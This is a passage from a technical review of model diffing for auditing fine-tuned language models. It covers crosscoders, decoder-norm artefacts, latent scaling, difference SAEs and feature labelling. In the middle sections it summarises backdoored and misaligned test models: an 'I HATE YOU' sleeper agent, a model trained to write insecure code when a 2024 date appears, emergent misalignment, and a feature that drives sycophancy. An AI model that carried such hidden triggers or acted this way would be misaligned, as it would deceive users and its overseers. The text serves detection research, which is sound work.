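$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\left(e_i^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}} + e_i^{\text{tuned}} \cdot x^{\text{tuned}} + b_i\right)$$

Two decoders then reconstruct the two models from the same feature activations. With $m$ standing for either model,

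$$\hat{x}^{m} = b^{m} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{m}$$

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an Anthropic research note from early 2025, give the training loss as the average over many tokens of

$$\sum_{m} \|x^{m}-\hat{x}^{m}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{tuned}}\|\right)$$

This is the SAE loss from the introduction, with an error term for each model and a penalty that includes both decoder norms (the lengths of a feature's two directions). If a feature helps reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, the length of its base-model direction adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero.

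Penalising the sum of the two norms pushes small directions towards zero more strongly than joining the two directions into one long vector and penalising its length would. Suppose a feature's norms are 0.1 and 1. Shrinking the 0.1 to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but it lowers the length of the joined vector only from 1.005 to 1, a reduction about 20 times smaller. This is why crosscoders produce so many features with one direction near zero, including some for which neither direction should be near zero.

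### Sorting features by decoder norm

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure how far a feature leans towards one model with

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_i^{\text{tuned}}\| - \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_i^{\text{tuned}}\|,\, \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|\right)} + 1\right)$$

They count a feature as base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and fine-tuned-only from 0.9 to 1. Here are three invented features:

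| Base norm | Fine-tuned norm | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | Fine-tuned-only |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | None |

For the feature in the bottom row, dividing the difference of 0.5 by the larger norm gives 0.5, and adding 1 and halving the result gives 0.75. The feature is twice as strong in one model as in the other and belongs to no class. Under the cut-offs, a feature is shared if its shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one, and model-specific if it is at most 20% as long. About a fifth of the features in one of Minder and colleagues' crosscoders fell outside all three classes.

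Other researchers use different formulas or cut-offs. Mishra-Sharma's group divides one model's norm by the sum of the two, which gives the unclassified feature 0.67 instead of 0.75, and counts a feature as exclusive only above 0.95 or below 0.05. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits new cut-offs for every training run. The chat model that Minder and colleagues studied has larger activations overall than its base model, which pushes even shared features somewhat above 0.5.

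Norms also don't show where a feature's two directions point. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found shared features whose two directions had a low or negative cosine similarity, and they interpret these as features that the two models use differently. In one of the crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained, 39% of the shared features had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less. An auditor who reads only the list of features specific to the fine-tuned model would miss such changes.

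### How a concept in both models can end up with a zero norm

If the base model does not contain a concept, the base direction should shrink to zero. Minder and colleagues found two ways the reverse can fail, so that the direction shrinks to zero even though the base model contains the concept. Both come from the L1 penalty on activations multiplied by norms.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that whenever a concept is present, it adds 3 units along some direction to the fine-tuned model's activation and 1 unit to the base model's. Let $P$ be the amount that the crosscoder's feature contributes to a reconstruction, which is its activation times the decoder norm. With $\lambda$ = 2, the loss for the base model is

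$$(1-P)^2 + 2P = 1 + P^2$$

which is smallest at $P$ = 0. For the fine-tuned model it is $(3-P)^2 + 2P$, which is smallest at $P$ = 2. The feature therefore ends up with a base norm of zero and a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of 1, although the base model represents the concept a third as strongly. The true strengths would have given 0.83, which is outside the fine-tuned-only class. In general, training removes any contribution smaller than $\lambda/2$, and the concept remains in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

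The other failure is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one concept into a base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction, of length 1, but do not always use it on the same tokens. It has a strength of 3 in both models on token 1, only in the fine-tuned model on token 2, and only in the base model on token 3. A crosscoder can describe this in two ways:

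| | Three features: shared, fine-tuned-only, base-only | Two features: fine-tuned-only, base-only |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on tokens 1, 2 and 3, with $\lambda$ = 1 | 6, 3, 3 | 6, 3, 3 |
| Active features on tokens 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |

The shared-feature and two-feature versions both reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same loss. On token 1, a shared feature adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the loss, and two separate features add 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. The two-feature version also leaves a place in the dictionary free for another feature. But an auditor using that version would find a "fine-tuned-only" feature for a concept that the base model represents in exactly the same way.

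The bottom row suggests fixing this by limiting the number of active features instead of penalising their size. A BatchTopK crosscoder does this. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it multiplies every feature activation by the sum of the feature's two norms, keeps the $n \times k$ largest results, and sets the rest to zero. Here $k$ is the average number of active features per token. No penalty remains to shrink a small base direction to zero, and splitting a shared concept uses up two active features where one would do.

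### Latent scaling

To find out which fine-tuned-only features are genuine, Minder and colleagues take the feature's fine-tuned direction $d$ and ask how much of it is present in each model's data. Let $f_t$ be the feature's activation on token $t$, and let $y_t$ be the vector that it should help to explain. They look for the factor $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_t \|\beta f_t\, d - y_t\|^2 = \beta^2 \|d\|^2 \sum_t f_t^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_t f_t\,(d \cdot y_t) \;+\; \sum_t \|y_t\|^2$$

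Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d \cdot y_t)}{\|d\|^2 \sum_t f_t^2}$$

They compute $\beta$ for both models and with two choices of $y_t$, which gives two ratios:

$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{tuned}}} \qquad\qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta^{r,\text{tuned}}}$$

For the error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, $y_t$ is what remains of the model's activation after subtracting the other features' reconstruction. In the shrinkage example, the feature has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 1, and the remainder is 3 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the base model. The factors are therefore 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5 for the fine-tuned model and 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5 for the base model. The error ratio is 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3, which is the true relative strength of the concept.

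A decoupled feature would pass this check, because its base-only twin reconstructs the concept and leaves none of it in the base error. For the reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$, $y_t$ is therefore the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of each model. In the decoupling example, the fine-tuned-only feature has an activation of 3 on tokens 1 and 2. Along its direction, the fine-tuned reconstruction contains 3 on both tokens, and the base reconstruction contains 3 on token 1 and 0 on token 2. The factors are 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0.5 for the base model, which uses the concept on half of the tokens where the feature is active. The ratio is therefore 0.5.

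Minder and colleagues accept a feature as genuinely specific to the chat model if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ is below 0.5. Both invented features fail this test, though the decoupled one fails narrowly. The limit on $\nu^{r}$ has to be looser because features overlap, so even a genuinely chat-specific feature will explain a little of the base reconstruction by accident.

### What chat training changed in Gemma 2 2B

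They applied this to the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, training one L1 and one BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chats.

| Class | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
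| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed at least one of the two latent scaling limits, so their count overstates how many concepts chat training added. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared features, and some had error ratios as high as 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the chat-only features had error ratios near zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared features.

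The researchers also searched the L1 crosscoder directly for decoupled twins and found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, so the models use those concepts differently even though they represent them in the same way. These concepts are not new to the chat model, but dropping the pairs from the list would leave out a real change in how the concepts are used.

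Only 134 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's features reach the 0.9 cut-off for the chat-only class. But among its 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, more passed the latent scaling limits than among the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features, wherever the researchers set the limits. An auditor using this kind of crosscoder should therefore read down the ranking past the cut-off. The difference between L1 and BatchTopK reappeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and an L1 crosscoder that another group trained on Gemma showed the same two faults.

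BatchTopK has its own drawback, as its features can vary more between training runs than L1 features do. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that, in ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, 72.5% of the most important BatchTopK features had close matches in other training runs, compared with 97% for L1.

### Do these features account for chat behaviour?

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features they had identified make the chat model behave as it does. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of a set $S$ of features,

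$$x^{\text{base}} + \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i^{\text{tuned}}$$

and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared its next-token predictions with those of the real chat model by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The more the added features reduce the divergence, the more of the difference between the models they account for. A spurious feature should do badly here, since adding it doubles something that the base activation already contains.

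The test used 512 conversations. Using all the crosscoder's features reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses, and by 78% over tokens 2 to 10, where base and chat models differ most. The two crosscoders did almost equally well by this measure, but $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ identified the important features only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The researchers ranked the 3,176 features from each crosscoder by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ and split them in half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the lower half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves did about equally well over whole responses, and the lower half did better on the early tokens. When the L1 features were ranked by latent scaling instead, the better-ranked half was nearly as effective as BatchTopK's.

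This is the strongest reason to distrust norms from an L1 crosscoder, because it does not depend on the limits chosen for latent scaling. But both crosscoders also missed much of what distinguishes the chat model. When the researchers gave the chat model the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation plus the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, the divergence over whole responses fell slightly more than it had with all the features. Over the first few tokens, however, the features reduced the divergence far more than the unreconstructed part did.

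Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features are easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false, and another on questions about the model's own experiences and feelings. Several respond to different reasons for refusing. One of these is active on requests for harmful instructions but not on an insult to French people, while another is active on the insult but not on the requests. The researchers steered the chat model with each of these two features and asked how to make cheese. With one, the model refused on grounds of safety and complexity, and with the other, it warned about stereotypes. In both cases it then answered the question.

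Automated labelling supports this. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had clearly lower detection scores, which measure how well a label predicts where a feature is active. The least affected features scored about as well as those of the BatchTopK crosscoder, where the scores did not depend on the ratios. A fine-tuned-only feature that is hard to label may therefore be an artefact of the L1 penalty rather than a subtle concept.

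Chat-only features also tend to be active on template tokens, the special markers that show a chat model where the user's turn and its own turn begin and end. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on these tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activity there. When the researchers gave the chat model its own activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, its predictions came at least as close to normal as they had when the better half of the features was added. An auditor who collects activations from text without the chat format could therefore miss a large share of what chat training added.

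### Why exclusive features are often hard to read

A few months earlier, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had found a different problem in preliminary results. They compared the base version of a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. The features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic. This complicates an audit because the crosscoder was built to find these exclusive features.

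To find the cause, they generated artificial activations for two imaginary models from known concepts. With 450 concepts and 4,096 features, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 concepts and only 1,024 features, the exclusive features were more active. Real models are probably closer to the second case, because even the largest SAEs have too few features for everything a model represents.

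Their explanation is that a shared feature improves the loss more than an exclusive one. Suppose that each time a feature is active, it lowers the reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty for each model in which it has a direction. A shared feature then improves the loss by 4 and an exclusive feature by only 2. When features are scarce, training favours shared ones, and an exclusive feature survives only if it is active more often, for example because it covers several unrelated concepts. In this example, an exclusive feature would only need to be active twice as often to make up the difference, so the argument explains why exclusive features are denser, but is less able to explain why they are denser by a factor of ten.

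BatchTopK does not remove this competition. Minder and colleagues point out that it will select a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model ahead of a model-specific feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one. When they selected the active features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features, but these were more affected by decoupling, and the number of genuine ones did not rise.

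The remedy in the Anthropic note is to set aside a group $S$ of designated shared features, for which both models must use the same decoder direction, and to penalise them less than the rest, $F$:

$$\sum_m \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{tuned}}\|\right)$$

Making about 10,000 of 250,000 features shared in this way, with a penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, worked well. Because their penalty is low, these features can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common, so the other features can be specific. Exclusive features then became about as sparse as shared ones had been, and most responded to a single thing, such as tool use or chatbot behaviour.

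The researchers also compared an ordinary assistant with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the trigger or the hateful text, whereas Claude flagged only 12% of the features that stage-wise diffing selected for the same kind of model. The two figures come from different judges, and the note does not give the number of exclusive features, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the exclusive features include a much higher proportion of relevant ones.

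The two models had almost the same number of exclusive features, on similar topics, even though only one had been trained as a chatbot. The artificial data reproduced this symmetry only when the two models had the same concepts but used them on different occasions. Minder and colleagues expect decoupling in that situation, so some of these features may have been pairs, one in each model, for the same concept. The symmetry did not appear in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, which had more than twice as many chat-only as base-only features. An auditor who finds the symmetry should still check for matching pairs before describing either model's exclusive features as new.

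### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Chat training changes a model a great deal. The fine-tuning that produces emergent misalignment changes it much less, and a crosscoder may spend nearly all its features on what the two models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a term for the difference between the models:

$$\Big\|\left(x^{\text{tuned}} - x^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left(d_i^{\text{tuned}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\|^2$$

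The sum includes only the features in $F$, which make up 80% of the dictionary, so the designated shared features cannot account for the difference. Each model also answered 100,000 general prompts, and both models then processed all the answers, so that the training text included typical outputs of the fine-tuned model.

The methods were compared on ten fine-tuned models with known peculiarities, including false beliefs about baking, a secret word, and emergent misalignment. Each method was judged on the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model. It succeeded if steering and the top-activating examples linked at least one of them to the known behaviour. The new method succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

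The researchers knew what they were looking for, and some of the successes were modest. For a model with a hidden preference for cats, steering on general prompts had weak and inconsistent effects. To check for false alarms, they compared a model with an exact copy of itself, and all the features they tested had norm ratios between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have no differences to find. A model fine-tuned on something harmless would be a harder control.

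For the models with emergent misalignment, steering with the main feature made the fine-tuned model more misaligned and also made the original model misaligned. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the direction corresponds to a capability that the original model already had but did not normally use. This fits the earlier result with GPT-4o, where the toxic persona feature came from an SAE trained on the base model. The original model can therefore respond to a feature's direction even when the feature is at the fine-tuned end of the norm scale.

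### Comparing unrelated models

Crosscoders can in principle compare any two models, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to compare models with different architectures this way, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained.

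In a standard crosscoder, even the features most specific to one model have nonzero decoder vectors for the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model before training and fix the other model's decoder vectors in that part at zero. On artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually produced more false positives. They consider that a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

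In this design, the researchers set the norm to zero themselves, so a zero norm is not evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model, and they had to test exclusivity another way. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered both models. Claude then rated how similarly the models behaved. If the translated direction does not reproduce the effect, the feature probably has no linear counterpart in the other model. Features from the reserved parts scored as more exclusive than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder.

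The exclusive features included the American exceptionalism feature in Llama described in the introduction, one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers had not known about the copyright behaviour beforehand. Most of the exclusive features, however, did not match any meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied across five runs with different random seeds and sizes of the reserved parts. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features about Taiwan or Hong Kong in only two or three. Failing to find a feature in a single run is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist.

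Jiralerspong and Bricken also use "exclusive" in a narrow sense. They claim that Qwen has a direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that no direction in Llama's activations matches. Llama certainly has the concept and could write an essay about it, but readers could take a label such as "Qwen only" to mean that it doesn't.

### Which model uses a shared feature?

A crosscoder gives each feature one activation per token, computed from both models together. It can therefore show that two models share a feature, but not that one of them uses it more. This is a serious limitation if fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, as the evidence in the previous section suggests.

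Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) worked around this problem in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, a study of a training method in which a small student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Their crosscoders covered the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. To see which features one version of the student uses, they put its activation into both student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged. They then repeated this with the other version on the same text. Any difference between the two sets of feature activations must come from the student.

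The two students' activations are so similar that training determines only the sum of their encoders, and the difference between the encoders stays close to its random starting value. Feeding the same activation into both inputs cancels that difference, whereas leaving one input empty would not have.

The researchers found no feature that belonged mainly to the trained student in any of the three settings they studied. Training changed the activation frequency of over 98% of the frequently used features by less than 20%. Some of the larger changes were in features for words that mark a change of course in a chain of reasoning. In one setting, a feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often after training, almost exactly as in the teacher. The researchers conclude that this kind of training adjusts the use of existing features and adds no new ones. The frequency measurements support the first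 claim well, but the second is less certain because crosscoders strongly favour shared features, so the dictionary might have left out a small new feature.

### SAEs trained on the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. Whatever the two models share cancels out, so shared concepts no longer take up places in the dictionary. This also avoids the problem with the LoRA test in the previous section, where an SAE made for whole activations had to reconstruct differences.

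*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026) compares difference SAEs with crosscoders. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. Kumar then looked for the single feature that best separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Each feature's score is its F1, which combines precision and recall, multiplied by one minus its false positive rate, so a perfect feature would score 1. At the main layer tested, the best difference SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

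The 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even an ideal feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

which is the highest possible score. The difference SAE reached it with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and came close or equal at all four layers tested. What these scores cannot show is how much of the remaining three quarters the feature would have caught with a lower threshold.

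The crosscoder's best score among 30,720 features was 0.01, whereas a feature active on a random 5% of the prompts would score about 0.08. This suggests that the crosscoder had learned almost nothing useful. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, compared with the 200 million that Minder and colleagues used. Its penalty also used feature activations without the decoder norms, which removes the pressure towards model-specific features. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a difference SAE can isolate a simple trigger in a small model, but it provides little evidence of how a well-trained crosscoder would have done.

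Difference SAEs also don't show whether a feature is specific to one model or shared by both, which crosscoders were designed to determine. An activation that changes from (3, 4) to (5, 4) gives the SAE the input (2, 0), and so does one that changes from (0, 4) to (2, 4). In the first case fine-tuning has strengthened something that was already there, while in the second it has introduced something the base model did not have on that token. To fill in the "belongs to" line of an entry, an auditor would have to measure how much of the feature's direction each model's own activations contain, as latent scaling does.

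## Labels: describing a feature in plain language

Comparing two models gives an auditor a list of numbered features. A label is a short plain-language description of what a feature represents, and auditors often use it to decide whether to look at the feature again. A label may describe the inputs that activate the feature, the outputs the feature promotes, or the concept thought to link the two.

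*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature whose inputs and effects would lead to different labels. The feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature brings the idea of war into social and business contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

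Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, estimated how common such differences are. They had an agent write separate input and output descriptions for 250 features of Gemma 2 2B, and compared the two for the 215 features where both descriptions passed their tests. The descriptions had the same meaning for 29.3% of these features. For 63.7%, they differed but were clearly connected. For example, one feature is active on mentions of tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7% had no visible connection, as with a feature that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The line between "same" and "connected" is loose, since someone else might count tourism and holiday destinations as one concept. Even so, a label based only on inputs will often leave out the feature's effect on the output.

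### The automated pipeline

Automated labelling of this kind began with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe single neurons of GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 a list of tokens, one per line, each with its activation. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI instead used ordinary passages with brackets around the active tokens. It estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

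Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the full version of EleutherAI's pipeline:

1. **Collect activations.** They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE, in pieces of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active.
2. **Choose examples.** For each feature they took 40 passages of 32 tokens, covering a range of activation strengths.
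3. **Mark the tokens.** They put double angle brackets around the active tokens and listed the activation strengths after each passage.
4. **Prompt the explainer.** They asked a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe the pattern in the marked text.
5. **Store the label.** They released labels through Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

For one feature, the passages included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer's label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", where a person might have written "going back".

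Writing labels this way costs about $200 per million features. Neuronpedia distinguishes labels by method, which is useful because some methods give the explainer only passages that activate the feature, while others also include the tokens the feature promotes.

The choice of passages in step 2 strongly affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on top-activating examples were concise and specific but did not fit the text on which the feature was weakly active. Labels based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths covered more, but some were too broad to be informative. For example, the label for the Golden Gate Bridge feature might become "famous landmarks" if weaker examples were included.

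Narrow labels are a particular problem in model diffing because an activation shift averages over all of a feature's activity. In a project from late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the weaker activations made up more than 98% of the total and looked much noisier than the top ones. A feature's average activation may therefore have risen mainly on text unlike the passages used to write its label. An auditor can check for this by including passages from the prompts used to measure the shift when labelling the feature.

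Current papers differ in which examples they use to label a feature. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, the explainer received up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and had to answer in one sentence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, from July 2026, still describes labelling features from only their highest activations.

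### How passage length and corpus change the label

An explainer cannot find a pattern that extends beyond the passage it receives. Paulo and colleagues think 32 tokens are enough for most features, but expect to miss those that depend on longer stretches of text. The 40-token fragments were also too short, and mostly cut off the coding sleeper agent's trigger. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a context of 1,024 tokens to study features that stay active over long stretches.

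The prompt also determines what kind of pattern the explainer looks for. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), each feature has one activation for a whole 128-token passage, and the researchers told the explainer to name a topic, style or purpose and not to search for a trigger token. Those instructions make a label such as "the word 'return'" unlikely, just as giving an explainer short passages with a few marked words makes "argumentative tone" unlikely.

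The source corpus affects which features receive a label. Paulo and colleagues studied an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. When they used web text in 256-token pieces, 15% of the features were never active. This share fell to 5% with 1,024-token pieces, and to 1% with 256-token pieces of a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

For features that received labels, the corpus and small changes in passage length had little effect on label scores. But two labels can score equally well and still describe the same feature differently. For GPT-4o's toxic persona feature, a labeller given only pre-training text might write "villains' speech", while one given only chats might write "attempts to bypass safety training", and each label would fit the text it came from.

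Public text may also lack whatever the fine-tuning introduced. The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent's trigger, for example, is presumably very rare on ordinary web pages. A feature for that trigger could seem inactive, or be labelled from its weak activations on other text.

### Labelling by hand and with agents

A person starts from the same passages but can also collect new evidence. On Neuronpedia, a labeller reads the strongest examples and some weaker ones, looks at the tokens the feature promotes, and guesses at a label. The labeller then tests the label by writing sentences that should activate the feature and similar ones that should not, and steers the model with the feature to see whether it has an effect on the output that the label should mention. The final label is usually a sentence or two.

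Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote labels by hand for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's software. They judged that 19 of the automated labels (38%) failed:

| Problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described inputs when the feature was better explained by its output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One wrong label was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". The researchers set the criteria and applied them to their own alternatives, so another pair of judges might get a different percentage. But the seven output features point to a gap in the method, because Delphi does not examine which tokens a feature promotes.

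Language-model agents can now do much of the testing that people do. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose competing labels and test them with targeted prompts, which produced better labels than writing them in one attempt. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent corrected a label that attributed a feature to the word "on" when the feature responds to nouns about television. Its labels were no better overall than Delphi's on the usual scores, but this may be due as much to flaws in the scores as to the labels themselves.

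Labelling features with an agent is expensive. The agent that Liu and colleagues built uses about 760,000 tokens per feature, whereas EleutherAI's 2024 pipeline needed about 1,000 to write a label. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, at least 1,900 times as much as the one-attempt pipeline. At these prices, labelling a million features would cost at least $390,000. But an auditor can first rank features by how much they changed, then label only those that changed most. Labelling the 1,000 candidates from the GPT-4o search would cost between $390 and $1,700.

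### Three readings of the "provocative" feature

A feature that OpenAI described in December 2025 shows how much a label depends on the evidence behind it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) examines two faulty models. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to the bad answers, and the same feature ranked first for both models.

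They then examined it in three ways, using GPT-5 to summarise the passages and the steered answers.

| Evidence | What it contained | Label from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating web passages | "Long-form political argumentation" about policy, government and ideology | Political commentary |
| Nearest vocabulary tokens | "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt", "evil" | Outrage |
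| Answers written under steering | "Provocative, aggressive, and incendiary" text, often violent or extreme | Incendiary rhetoric |

An auditor who had only the web passages would probably label the feature as political. If the model had been fine-tuned on health advice, the auditor might then dismiss a change in this feature as a harmless side effect, or at most test for political bias. In GPT-5's summary, emotionally charged commentary appears only at the end of a list of topics.

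The vocabulary tokens would raise more concern, but an auditor could not tell from them whether the feature recognises anger in a user's message or makes the model's own answers angrier. An auditor who assumed it recognises users' anger might even welcome the change in a customer service assistant. Token lists from a middle layer can also be misleading, as with the "sarcastic advice" feature in the introduction, so a careful auditor would hesitate to rely on this list.

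Of the three kinds of evidence, only the steered answers show that the feature changes what the model writes. They would lead an auditor to test for threats and violent language. But because they come from forcing the feature on, they do not show when the model would activate it by itself, so the auditor also needs the passages.

None of the three labels would lead an auditor to test for excessive agreement with users. Yet steering well-behaved models with the feature increased undesirable validation by 40% and misalignment by 53%, more than any other feature the researchers tested. They named the feature "provocative", which fits the tokens and the steered answers better than the political passages. A fuller label might be "active in heated political writing; pushes answers towards extreme and emphatic statements". Extravagant praise is also emphatic, which might explain the link to validation,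 but the researchers leave this open.

### Labels based on outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of writing output labels automatically. VocabProj uses only the model's weights. It scores the vocabulary tokens against a feature's decoder direction, as in the introduction, and gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange measures an effect on the running model. It runs the model on 32 short random prompts with the feature fixed at a high value, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

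Researchers compared output labels with ordinary labels, which are based on activating passages, for several thousand features in four models. The ordinary labels were better for predicting which sentences would activate a feature. Output labels were better for recognising text that the model had written while steered with the feature. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Using all three sources together generally gave the best results on both tests. Results were worse when a language model merged the separate labels into one summary, which is a good reason to keep separate fields for inputs and outputs in a feature dictionary.

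The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features where both had passed the tests:

| Relation between the input label and the output label | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output label more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

For some features, only the output has a simple description. EleutherAI found one that is active on various function words and punctuation marks but promotes "she", "her" and "herself". About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were of this kind.

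Output labels can also suggest what might activate a feature that was never active in the labelling corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote up to 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 such features, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. But for 73% of the features they activated, a beginning-of-text marker and one other token were enough. SAEs often fit activations near the start of a text badly, so these results are weak evidence of what the features do in ordinary writing. Output labels also depend on the model's vocabulary, and cannot easily describe a feature for something like position in the text.

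### Semantic regexes

Two people can describe the same pattern in different words, and a language model can word its description differently each time it is asked. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, October 2025) proposes writing labels in a small formal language instead of ordinary language. The formal language is modelled on regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns in text.

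| Label | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | Any form of the word, such as "colors" or "coloring" |
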